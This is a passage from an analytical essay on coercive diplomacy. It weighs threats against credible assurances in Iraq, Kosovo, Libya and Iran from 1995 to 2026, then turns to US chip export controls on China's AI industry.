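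In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Saddam's officials assumed that their secrets were out. They packed documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had been a real attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, however, the documents showed a larger biological weapons effort than the UN had suspected. Western governments concluded that Iraq was a skilled liar with more to hide, so the disclosure made sanctions relief less likely.

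American officials then made the problem worse. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and called for a change of government in Baghdad. Saddam told his advisers more than once that his options were "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. Congress made Saddam's removal official policy that October, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December.

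Some analysts think the sanctions did not hurt Saddam enough, because he passed the pain on to ordinary Iraqis. The tapes are evidence against this, since they record him and his advisers repeatedly discussing how to end the sanctions. Another explanation is that the demands were too large. Inspectors wanted access to palaces and to Saddam's security services, and a list of weapons sites could also serve as a list of bombing targets. Pauly accepts that this explanation has force, especially from 1998. It is hard to separate from his own, because Albright said in a single speech both that Saddam had to go and that disarming would not help him.

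The run-up to the 2003 invasion fits neither account neatly. Saddam let inspectors return in late 2002, although he had more reason than ever to expect an attack, and Pauly counts this as a failed test of his own theory. Two days before the invasion, President George W. Bush gave Saddam a last exit condition, to leave the country, but Bush had said in private that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

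### Kosovo: published conditions and changed terms

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro, to stop President Slobodan Milošević's campaign against the ethnic Albanian majority in the Serbian province of Kosovo. On 12 April NATO's foreign ministers published five conditions. Milošević had to end the violence, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, accept an international military presence, let the refugees return and work towards a political settlement. Later that month NATO's leaders added that they would suspend the bombing once he had accepted these conditions and visibly begun to withdraw his forces on a precise timetable.

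This was an unusually good exit condition because outsiders could observe a withdrawal, and NATO did not require a completed result before it would stop. The conditions also did not include Milošević's removal. NATO's nineteen members could easily have made different demands, so the published text gave Belgrade some protection against an ally that wanted more.

On 3 June, Milošević accepted the terms that the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, and a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, had brought to Belgrade. NATO suspended the bombing on 10 June, after Yugoslav forces started to leave. Milošević stayed in power until October 2000, when an election defeat and mass protests in Belgrade forced him out.

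Milošević held out for seven weeks after NATO announced its conditions, which is a reason not to give the conditions too much credit. During those weeks, Russia, which he had hoped would support him, sent its envoy to help deliver NATO's main demands, while NATO hit Serbia's electricity supply and openly discussed a ground invasion. Either the loss of Russian support or the prospect of a ground war could explain why he gave way in June and not in April.

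The terms had also improved for Yugoslavia. The draft agreement it rejected before the war would have let NATO troops move throughout the country, and provided for a meeting after three years to settle Kosovo's future. The June terms confined the troops to Kosovo, put the province under UN administration and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over it. Milošević may have complied because NATO was asking for less, in which case Kosovo would be evidence about the effect of a demand's size as much as its clarity.

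Milošević left nothing comparable to Saddam's tapes, so what he believed is largely guesswork. He accepted the terms a week after a UN tribunal indicted him for war crimes, though the indictment should have made him resist harder if he feared that complying would lead to prison. Perhaps he thought that staying in office would protect him, which it did for sixteen months.

### Libya: private assurances and the war of 2011

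Muammar Qaddafi spent three decades trying to acquire nuclear weapons. According to Pauly, the United States wanted him out of power for much of that time, which left nothing to bargain over. American and UN sanctions also covered several grievances at once, including the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

In 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands on Libya. UN sanctions would stop if Libya surrendered two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would continue until it gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the men in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. But the deal did not end Libya's nuclear programme, and in 2001 or 2002 Libya paid at least $100 million for a uranium enrichment plant from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer.

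Qaddafi's son approached British intelligence early in 2003, and secret talks began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi suspected a trap. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact, and the Americans and British replied that Libya had to disarm before they would guarantee anything. Meetings in April, May and August made little progress.

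The coercers kept the talks away from people who might wreck them. Bush assigned the talks to the CIA, and neither John Bolton, the senior arms control official at the State Department, nor the Israeli government knew about them. At the first meeting, in a Geneva hotel, the American negotiator Stephen Kappes saw the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walk into the breakfast room. His British colleague hurried to steer the Libyans to another floor.

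In October 2003 the CIA and British intelligence seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Bolton wanted to announce the seizure, but the White House kept it quiet and the negotiators told Libya in private. Qaddafi's son later said this discretion convinced his father of their good faith. Libya admitted a first team of inspectors within two weeks but withheld much about its nuclear work. In November the negotiators handed over a recording of Khan discussing the enrichment plant with the head of Libya's nuclear programme, and Libya gave the next inspectors designs for a warhead.

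On 13 December American troops captured Saddam, and six days later Libya announced that it would give up its weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the timing to argue that the Iraq war had frightened Qaddafi into disarming. Pauly points out that Libya had already revealed its most secret work by then. He reports that the capture made Qaddafi hesitate, until British Prime Minister Tony Blair promised him in a half-hour phone call that a clear admission would bring a positive response.

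This is good evidence that fear alone did not close the deal, but fear and reassurance are hard to separate here. Telling Libya about the intercepted ship showed restraint, but also showed that Libya could no longer buy equipment unnoticed. Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have talked about the evidence at the UN, as he had with Iraq. Decades of sanctions had also deprived Libya's oil industry of investment. Most of the testimony comes from Qaddafi's son and from Western officials who took part in the talks and had reason to credit their own diplomacy, as Cheney had reason to credit the war.

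Washington lifted most of its sanctions on Libya within two years of the 2003 bargain. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations, and Britain signed a letter promising not to use force against Libya. In 2011 Qaddafi set out to crush an uprising, and American, British and other NATO aircraft helped the rebels overthrow him. The rebels killed him that October. Memoirs of the decisive White House meeting suggest that none of President Barack Obama's senior advisers raised the 2003 bargain. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried about the lesson Iran might draw.

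Whether the United States broke its coercive assurance to Libya depends on how broadly one reads it. The sanctions over weapons ended as promised, and the 2011 intervention was about the threat to civilians. But the diplomat William Burns had told the Libyans in 2001 that Washington had no interest in changing their regime, and that limit held for less than ten years. A ruler deciding whether to disarm would take little comfort from the fact that the intervention wasn't about weapons. Libya's compliance shows that an assurance can work without being reliable, because the target only needs to believe it enough when deciding.

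### Iran in 2003: concessions without assurance

Iran is the strongest evidence against Pauly's argument. In 2002 satellite pictures exposed a secret enrichment plant there, and in the spring of 2003 the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq, citing weapons that turned out not to exist. Iran did have a weapons programme, and its planners wanted five warheads. By the end of 2003 the government had shut down the organisation running the programme, dropped its plans for a test, suspended enrichment and agreed to stricter inspections.

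The United States had offered nothing in return. Iran reportedly sent Washington a proposal for wide-ranging talks, whose first request was that the United States stop supporting a change of Iran's political system. Washington did not answer. Pauly concludes that extreme fear was enough to make Iran gamble on conceding.

This result is consistent with the compliance rule, but not with the claim that coercion always needs deliberate reassurance. If the punishment is large enough, a government can gain by complying even when that reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose an invasion would be a loss of 300 to the government on the invented scale used earlier, and complying would cut the chance of one by only 0.2. Complying would still reduce its expected loss by 60, which is more than the 40 that the programme is worth.

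Iran also gave up less than it seemed to, because it moved some of the research to civilian settings, where it could deny the purpose, and hid other parts. It resumed enrichment-related work in 2005, after talks with Britain, France and Germany failed. Pauly blames the failure partly on the absence of the United States, which could have punished Iran whatever the Europeans promised. But by then American troops were fighting an insurgency in Iraq and an invasion of Iran had become much less likely, so the weaker threat explains the reversal about as well as the missing assurance does.

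### Iran in 2015: writing relief into the deal

For the next several years, the United States and its partners tried different combinations of pressure and reassurance. In 2006 they offered Iran a package that left open the possibility of some enrichment, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice ruled out security assurances, and Iran refused. In 2009 Obama tried reassurance with little pressure. He sent the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, two letters and put new sanctions on hold, but this approach also failed.

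The sanctions then became far more severe. Iran's economy shrank by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, and its crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. Together with five other powers, they reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and a final one in July 2015. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its enrichment machines, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and accept close inspection. In return, the other side would lift its nuclear-related sanctions.

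Defining those sanctions took much of the work. The United States had been adding sanctions since 1979 over nuclear work, missiles, terrorism and human rights, and had often punished the same Iranian bodies for several of these. For example, it had labelled Iran's central bank a money launderer, although Gary Samore, one of the officials involved, later said that the label was of course aimed at the nuclear programme. The negotiators left the label in place but reconnected the bank to the international payments system. UN resolutions had combined nuclear and missile sanctions, so the negotiators agreed on a new resolution to replace them, which was the last part of the deal they settled.

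Iran's negotiators feared that Washington would remove sanctions under one justification and reimpose them under another. The final text made that a violation, and its annexes named the organisations that would get relief. Iran wanted the text to call the sanctions "terminated" and the Americans preferred "suspended", so they settled on "lifted".

Congress was the most likely to wreck the deal. In March 2015 forty-seven Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that a later president could easily revoke it. The Obama administration negotiated a law that gave Congress time to review the deal, but in practice Congress could block it only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. This let Obama promise sanctions relief for as long as he was president. The Iranians asked what would happen if a Republican won the next election. American negotiators replied that agreements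 tend to survive changes of government and that the world would criticise a president who abandoned this one. President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018.

The Obama administration also tried to stop Israel from bombing Iran during the diplomacy. It refused to supply tanker aircraft and its heaviest bunker-busting bombs, and it often sent senior officials to Israel because, as Samore put it, an attack during a visit would have been too embarrassing. Pauly notes that Iran became willing to bargain after the risk of an Israeli strike had passed, which is odd if threats alone produced the deal. But the dates are too close together to prove much. Israel's debate over an attack died down in the middle of 2012, about when the Oman channel opened, while American preparations for a strike were becoming more visible.

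Iran may instead have given in because the sanctions finally hurt enough. Others credit the election of President Hassan Rouhani in June 2013, or the American offer that August to accept a very limited enrichment programme. Pauly replies that the secret talks began before Rouhani took office and that Iran had turned down a similar hint about enrichment in 2006. But the 2006 hint was vague, and the interim agreement followed within three months of the firmer offer. All three factors were probably necessary for Iran to sign, and the record does not show whether the careful drafting on sanctions was also necessary.

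Khamenei distrusted the Americans throughout and told his officials in April 2015 not to be fooled by their smiles. Iran received legal relief from sanctions, and its economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, largely because of oil and gas. Iran still complained about its access to banks, and Samore had predicted that companies that had paid large American fines would be slow to return. A coercer that has frightened private firms away cannot bring them back just by honoring its own exit condition.

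### Public and private statements

The governments in these cases mainly reached their bargains in private talks and defined them in public texts. Secrecy kept opponents away from the Libyan and Iranian talks, and it let Khrushchev get a concession that Kennedy would not make openly. The public texts set out what compliance meant and what relief would follow, so Belgrade could read exactly what would stop the bombing and de Klerk knew which steps remained.

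Secrecy also let targets avoid confessing, giving them the deniability that Pauly's 2019 thesis recommended. South Africa told inspectors in 1991 that it had made weapons-grade uranium, and they did not ask whether it had built bombs with it. De Klerk revealed the arsenal only in 1993. Under the 2015 deal, Iran did not have to admit to the weapons work that American intelligence already knew about. In exchange for not requiring an admission about past work, the coercers gained access that helped them check current activity. A government hiding a large AI project might likewise open its data centres more readily if nobody required it to explain what it had been training.

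Whether a promise was public or secret did not determine whether it lasted. The United States kept both its public pledge on Cuba and its secret one on Turkey. Britain's signed letter did not protect Qaddafi, and the United States left the Iran deal even though the deal's text was published and ran to more than a hundred pages.

The effect of a hostile public statement is easier to see. Albright's speech gave Saddam good reason to ignore Resolution 687, and private reassurance could hardly have outweighed it while Congress was voting for his removal. A coercer that wants its exit condition believed must stop its own officials from contradicting it.

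### What a handful of cases can support

Pauly's four country studies cover 26 periods, and for each he rates the threat and the assurance as the target saw them. He rates the threat as highly credible in 22 periods, so readers can count how often a target conceded when it believed the threat.

| Credibility of the assurance, when the threat was highly credible | Periods | Target conceded at least partly |
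|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 7 | 7 |
| Low | 15 | 2 |

The two exceptions are Iran in 2003 and Iraq's return to inspections in 2002. The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. Pauly assigned the ratings himself, knowing how each period ended, and based them on both what the coercer was doing and what the target's leaders said. Neighbouring periods in one country are not independent tests. One of the seven successes is South Africa's disarmament, which he attributes mostly to domestic politics.

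The choice of countries also limits what these cases can show. Pauly lists 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes by threat, 15 of which produced some concession. For close study he wanted governments that had run a serious weapons programme, complied after coming under pressure, and left usable evidence. This excludes Israel and Pakistan, which never gave up their weapons, so the study cannot show whether careful assurance would have failed with the most determined governments. He also left out West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection. All four countries he chose were far weaker than the United States, and of the six cases here only Cuba involved a threat against a nuclear-armed great power.

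Targets also learn from how other targets are treated. South African officials kept quiet about their bombs in 1991 partly because they had seen how the UN treated Iraq, and Qaddafi feared ending up like Saddam. After Bolton, by then national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean state media replied that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force."

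## Iran from 2018 to 2026: threats and attacks during negotiations

Iran could soon judge American promises by its own experience, as North Korea was judging them by Libya's. On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal, and the White House announced in a fact sheet that the sanctions lifted under the deal would return. International inspectors had certified that Iran was keeping to the terms. In his remarks, published in The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*, Trump complained that Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies", so his case did not rest on cheating.

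Trump objected to the bargain itself, so Iran could not have saved it by complying with its terms. For a target, that is a worse precedent than a dispute over violations.

Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed 12 demands for a new agreement. Iran would have to stop all uranium enrichment and open every site in the country to inspectors, according to DW's *US top diplomat Pompeo issues list of demands to Iran* (2018). Other demands covered its missiles and the armed groups it supported. The Washington Times (2018) reported that in return Pompeo offered an end to all sanctions, full diplomatic relations and economic aid. The offer was generous, but it tied the nuclear demands to the others, and it came from a government that had just cancelled earlier sanctions relief.

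### Talks under a deadline in 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and indirect talks mediated by Oman opened on 12 April. NTD's *Key Takeaways From Trump’s Video Address on Iran Strikes* (2026) recounts that Washington wanted Iran to enrich less uranium, Iran wanted sanctions lifted, and the talks had a two-month deadline. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, 62 days after the talks opened, and the planned sixth round never took place. American forces then struck the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan.

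These strikes showed that negotiating did not protect Iran from attack, even with another meeting scheduled. Strictly speaking, they did not break a coercive assurance, because Iran had not accepted the American terms.

Trump declared the nuclear programme "obliterated" and warned Iran never to resume it. This was a deterrent demand, which Iran could in principle satisfy by doing nothing. The Korea Times' *How Trump's goals for Iran war shifted over six months* (2026) points out that when the next war began eight months later, Trump's aides justified it by saying that Iran had been only weeks from a bomb. That contradicts Trump's earlier claim that the programme had been obliterated.

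### The attack of 28 February 2026

Negotiations resumed on 6 February 2026. In *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not*, Bobby Ghosh writes that Iranian envoys offered to cap enrichment below the level the 2015 deal had allowed, and that the two sides were due to meet again the following week. On 27 February Trump said Iran would not say "the key words", meaning that it would never have a nuclear weapon. Gulf News' *In Iran attack, Trump pursues what he once rejected — regime change* noted that Iran had repeatedly said it was not seeking one. Western intelligence agencies had good reason to want more than words, given how far Iran had enriched its uranium. But a statement Iran had already made was useless as an exit condition, because it did not tell Iran what else to do.

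The United States and Israel attacked the next morning. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and officials Iran would have needed to conclude any agreement.

Trump announced the war in a video address, which Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to 'take over your government'* (2026) prints in full. He promised to destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its allied militias from destabilising the region and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. He told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. He offered immunity to soldiers and police who laid down their arms and threatened those who did not with "certain death". The threat and the assurance were both clear, but they were addressed to individuals, and the government they served had no terms it could accept.

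### War aims that grew and then shrank

On 6 March Trump wrote that there would be no deal "except UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER", to be followed by the selection of "acceptable" leaders. His senior officials were meanwhile describing four narrower military objectives, according to Michigan Public's *How Trump's Iran war objectives have shifted over time* (2026): no nuclear weapon, no navy, no ballistic missiles and no capacity to make more. Unlike in Iraq, where a secretary of state had contradicted a written exit condition, here the president contradicted his own officials, and a target would naturally give his words more weight.

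Trump soon retreated from his calls for surrender and regime change. On 13 March he said it did not matter whether Tehran announced a surrender as long as the United States was dominant. Ten days later he said regime change had happened "automatically" because the old leaders were dead, although Iran had replaced Khamenei with his son Mojtaba. By early April, when Trump was threatening to bomb Iran back to the "Stone Age", the list of goals published by Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, covered missiles, naval and security forces, and nuclear weapons, but not a change of government.

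| Date | Nuclear programme | Missiles | Iran's government | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | No enrichment at all | Limits in a new deal | Change its conduct in the region | Meet 12 demands, and all sanctions end |
| Spring 2025 | Less enrichment | Not central to the talks | Not a stated target | A deal within two months |
| 28 February 2026 | Never a nuclear weapon | Destroy them and the industry | Iranians should take it over | Immunity for soldiers who disarm |
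| 6 March 2026 | As before | As before | New, "acceptable" leaders | Unconditional surrender |
| Early April 2026 | Never a nuclear weapon | Destroy them and their production | Not listed | Washington decides when its goals are met |
| 17 June 2026 | No weapon, stockpile diluted, enrichment left to talks | Not mentioned | No interference in internal affairs | A final deal within 60 days |

The demand about missiles was probably harder for Iran to accept than the one about weapons it did not yet have. Iran could use its missiles to hurt an attacker, so giving them up would have worsened its odds in any later war. In Powell's model, concessions of this kind are dangerous.

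Iran also largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Reopening it became a leading American goal, although this goal had played no part in the decision to start the war. An aim that appears during a conflict makes the earlier aims look provisional, but this one is weak evidence that Washington's ambitions were growing, because Iran had created the problem itself.

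### From the Islamabad talks to the June memorandum

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. Three days later Vice President JD Vance led an American delegation of about 300 to Islamabad. The talks failed after two days, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. In the war's seventh week a reporter asked the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, when the president had decided to "capitulate" on his demand for unconditional surrender. The Center Square noted that the administration had not explained the change.

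On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) transcribes it as an American official read it to reporters. Both sides declared the war permanently over, "including in Lebanon", and agreed not to threaten or use force against each other or interfere in each other's internal affairs. This public text was the broadest declaration of limited aims that Iran had obtained from Washington during the war.

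The material terms came in two stages. The United States would begin lifting its blockade at once and finish within 30 days, let Iran sell oil, and release its frozen funds. Iran would use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and would leave its nuclear programme as it was. Negotiations on everything else would start only once these steps were under way, and had to finish within 60 days unless both sides agreed to more time. The final deal was to settle how Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, whether it could go on enriching, and the schedule for ending all sanctions. It would also include a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion and an American withdrawal from Iran's vicinity.

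Iran therefore received some relief before it made any nuclear concession, which suits a target that does not trust the coercer. The larger relief had no real exit condition. Sanctions would end on an agreed schedule, but no act by Iran would start it, and Washington could delay it by declining to agree.

Even the early relief was ambiguous. In the Axios transcript, the frozen funds become available "upon the implementation of the MOU". In Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a full stop comes before those words, so implementation only starts a discussion of procedures. The difference was worth billions to Iran, though Axios warned that its punctuation might be inexact.

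The memorandum left out missiles. As he left a summit in France, Trump conceded that Iran would have to keep "some" because it was "a little bit unfair" for it to have none, according to *What Trump promised on Iran versus what he got instead*.

### The breakdown in July

The most detailed account of what followed is *Fighting While Talking* (2026), by Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Ariane Tabatabai, a former Pentagon official. Curlee and Tabatabai write that the two governments had signed a sentence about the strait that each understood differently. Washington took it to mean that the strait would be open by the sixtieth day, while Tehran took it as recognition that Iran controlled the strait.

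A week after the signing, Iran struck a ship in the strait, and the United States answered with what it called "contained" strikes. Both sides stopped, and traffic recovered to 49 transits on 7 July, the most since the war began, compared with about 110 on a normal day. Then Iran hit three more tankers. The United States revoked the licence it had just granted for Iranian oil sales and struck about 90 targets in one night. It later widened the attacks to bridges, ports and the perimeter of the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran fired on American bases in Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan. On 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and traffic fell to 13 transits a day.

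Mediators kept working during the strikes, and in August Iran and Oman agreed on a plan for two shipping lanes. Inbound ships would use Iranian waters and outbound ships Omani waters, with no tolls at first. Trump had vowed never to accept tolls, and in mid-August he threatened to bomb Oman if it interfered. The 60-day window closed on 17 August without a final deal.

### Iran's demand for guarantees

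In September, Iran sent seven conditions for new talks to Washington through Qatar. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said they included an end to the war on all fronts and the release of frozen funds, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran sets seven conditions for talks with US through Qatar* (2026).

The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, stated the demand for assurance most plainly in November. Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as seeking "an agreement that would ensure there was no further war". He also wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going further, and said Iran was discussing possible confidence-building measures with mediators. He insisted on keeping the enriched uranium inside Iran but said a fair solution was possible. Trump said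 Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept.

An American pledge would cover only part of what Iran feared. Israel had started the fighting in June 2025 and joined in starting it in February 2026. It did not sign the June memorandum, although the United States and Iran had written the clause ending the war to cover "their allies". Hours before the signing, Israeli jets struck Beirut, and Trump called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and told him to stop. Curlee and Tabatabai report that American officials began to worry that Israel might assassinate Iran's negotiators, and warned Tehran. An adversary may learn more from such a warning than from a formal promise, because it showed that Washington was working against its own ally's possible plans, and also that Washington was not sure it could control that ally.

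Iran had the same difficulty with its own partners. Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement it backs, refused a US-brokered deal over Israeli forces in Lebanon and launched 147 rockets at those forces in one day. Israel retaliated, and Iran suspended the talks on Hormuz.

It is hard to see what guarantee would satisfy Araghchi. The memorandum provided for a binding UN Security Council resolution endorsing the final deal, but Trump left the 2015 deal even though a UN resolution had accompanied it. Ghosh proposes that outside powers act as guarantors, so that their reputations would also suffer if Washington went back on the deal.

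By early December both sides had resumed limited strikes, and Washington was still enforcing a naval blockade. Iran insisted the strait was closed, and a commander of its Revolutionary Guard navy put traffic at five or six ships a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), citing an Associated Press report, describes a draft interim agreement that Qatar had given both governments. Under the draft, the United States would lift the blockade and unfreeze some assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under its arrangement with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. Washington objected to the Omani arrangement.

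On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House, partly to make sure both carried the same message to Tehran, since the Qataris speak mostly to Iran's civilian leaders and the Emiratis to the head of the Revolutionary Guard. Three days later Araghchi said the United States could either meet the seven demands or take steps to build confidence and then discuss the demands, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) quotes him as saying that Iran had never left the table and adding, "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table."

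### The case that worthless promises defeated credible threats

Ghosh's April argument is a direct application of Pauly's assurance dilemma. After a campaign that the White House said had struck more than 13,000 targets, nobody in Tehran doubted that Trump would use force, but Iran did doubt that complying would bring relief. Trump had left a deal that Iran was observing, and then attacked while Iran was offering a stricter one. Ghosh thinks the "madman" reputation that Trump's advisers advertised deepened this doubt, because a leader who might do anything might also break any agreement.

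An American official told Axios in April that negotiators had reached the outline of a deal, but that the Revolutionary Guard then told Iran's delegation it did not speak for the Guard. Ghosh also partly blames Trump's record for this, since any Iranian who brings home a deal is giving up the country's leverage in return for a promise from a man who has broken his word before. If so, a poor record of keeping promises does harm even when the negotiators themselves are persuaded, because their rivals can use it against them.

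The June memorandum fits this argument poorly, because Iran did sign it. But the text required the United States to act first, and a government that put little faith in later promises would be expected to demand early relief. The July attacks fit the argument even less well, because Iran was receiving relief when it attacked the ships, and it lost the oil licence as a result. Distrust may explain why Iran wanted to keep control of the strait, but it falls far short of showing that Washington would have broken its promises.

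### The case that concessions taught Iran to hold out

Threats or attacks preceded most of Iran's concessions. Iran entered the 2025 talks under a deadline, offered tighter limits on enrichment in February 2026 as American forces gathered in the region, and accepted a ceasefire after more than five weeks of bombing. The August plan for the strait followed weeks of strikes. In The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran pushed for US-Iran war so ceasefire could be on its terms*, Araghchi instead says that those who had demanded surrender "begged for negotiations" soon after the war began. The February offer also weakens the case for the bombing, because Iran made it before the war.

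Curlee and Tabatabai think the United States signalled that more concessions were available when it accepted wording in the memorandum on sanctions, troops and non-interference that earlier administrations had refused. In their view, Iran had already gained some concessions and suffered the damage of the war, and saw no reason to end it. Trump had "already blinked once", the American public opposed the war, an election was near, and the Pentagon was warning about depleted munitions. Iran's leaders were fighting for survival and could wait.

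This is the argument that assurances invite defiance, and the compliance rule helps show when it holds. On the same invented scale, suppose an activity is worth 40 to the target, which faces a punishment of 100. If the chance of punishment is 0.8 after defiance and 0.3 after compliance, complying saves the target 50, so it gives way. If the coercer irrevocably grants half the relief in advance, only 50 of the punishment remains to be avoided, so complying saves 25 and the target refuses. The target also refuses if the early relief makes the coercer look tired of the fight and lowers the expected chance of punishment after defiance to 0.6, because complying then saves only 30 even with the full 100 at stake.

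Both calculations weigh against concessions made before the target complies, but not against promises that take effect only on compliance, because those give nothing away beforehand. The objection is strongest for concessions the coercer cannot reverse, such as money already spent. It is weaker for the oil licence, which Washington could and did revoke.

Events after July are hard to reconcile with the argument that generosity made Iran stubborn. The United States withdrew relief, struck targets along the coast and kept up a blockade. If the argument were right, withdrawing relief might have softened Iran's position, but in October Araghchi said that a return to war would not change it. A defender could reply that Iran had already learned how soon the United States tires of a conflict. The war contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections, so waiting may have looked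 like good judgement.

### Why the war cannot yet decide between them

Both explanations predict the refusals that have occurred. In the invented example, a target that does not trust the promise at all puts its chance of punishment after compliance at 0.6, so complying saves it only 20. A target that trusts the promise but thinks the coercer is wavering saves 30. Both savings are below the 40 needed to make compliance worthwhile, so both targets refuse, and the refusals look the same to an outside observer.

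Iran's public statements also do not show whether it feared another attack or was playing for time. A government that feared another attack would ask for guarantees, and so would one that was stalling, because waiting for guarantees looks reasonable. Historians could test Pauly's account of Iraq against Saddam's tapes, but no comparable record of Iran's deliberations is available. The government that refused terms in November was also not quite the same as the one that made the February offer, because the war had killed much of the old leadership and strengthened the Revolutionary Guard.

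The war does support the narrower conclusion that a lack of credible force cannot be the only reason coercion fails in such circumstances. Threats that were clearly not bluffs, carried out repeatedly over nine months, have not produced a nuclear agreement. Iran may value its uranium and its hold on the strait so highly that no assurance would have been enough.

If both sides accepted it, Qatar's proposal would be a better test than anything so far of whether distrust or early concessions are the main obstacle. Washington would lift the blockade first, and Iran would admit inspectors, whose presence outsiders could confirm. If distrust is the main obstacle, Iran would probably become more flexible about its uranium once the blockade has stayed lifted for a while and Israel has held its fire. If early concessions are the problem, Iran would probably take the money, let the inspectors in and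 demand more for further concessions.

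## US chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has put slower pressure on China's AI industry than it has put on Iran. Companies need a government licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or many of the machines that make them, and applications have mostly faced a presumption of denial. Two administrations have kept up these export controls, though neither told China to stop developing AI. The controls are the main case so far of sustained pressure on another state's AI development.

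### Coercion or denial

A government can use the same chip ban for coercion or denial. Coercion leaves the decision with the target, so a ban that China could end by closing a laboratory would be coercion. Denial takes away the means to do something, so its success doesn't depend on what the target decides. A ban that would stay in place whatever China did would give China no reason to change its behaviour, but that isn't a problem for a government that only wants denial.

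One can tell which of these the chip controls are by looking for an act by China that would end them. The original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls. The Bureau wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence work and surveillance. Its explanation of these aims names no Chinese act that would ease or end the controls. The only event the Bureau expected to end its new chip control was a multilateral regime adopting similar controls, which would replace the American one.

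A Chinese promise to stop using AI for weapons and surveillance would not answer all of the Bureau's complaints, though a Chinese official might infer from them that this was the condition for lifting the controls. The Bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes it harder to tell which items will end up in weapons. An agency that thinks it cannot tell the uses apart has little reason to trust a promise about military use. The Bureau also objected to China's ability to make such advanced chips at home, which no promise about their use would address.

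The United States does offer others relief from its export controls. Companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, can apply for removal. In July 2026 the United States eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates, partly because that government had committed to protecting American technology, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). American officials can therefore reward a government for its conduct, but they have set no comparable terms for Beijing.

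The clearest coercive threat in the controls is aimed at third countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia, for example, could avoid these penalties by policing its data centres, though the warning does not specify how much evasion a country must allow to count as tolerating it.

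Chinese officials call the controls coercion. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun using that phrase about the November rule. He seems to have meant bullying in general, and complained specifically about interference in trade between China and other countries. That complaint fits the American threat to third countries better than the ban on China itself.

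### From "as large of a lead as possible" to H200 sales

Three weeks before the first rule, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

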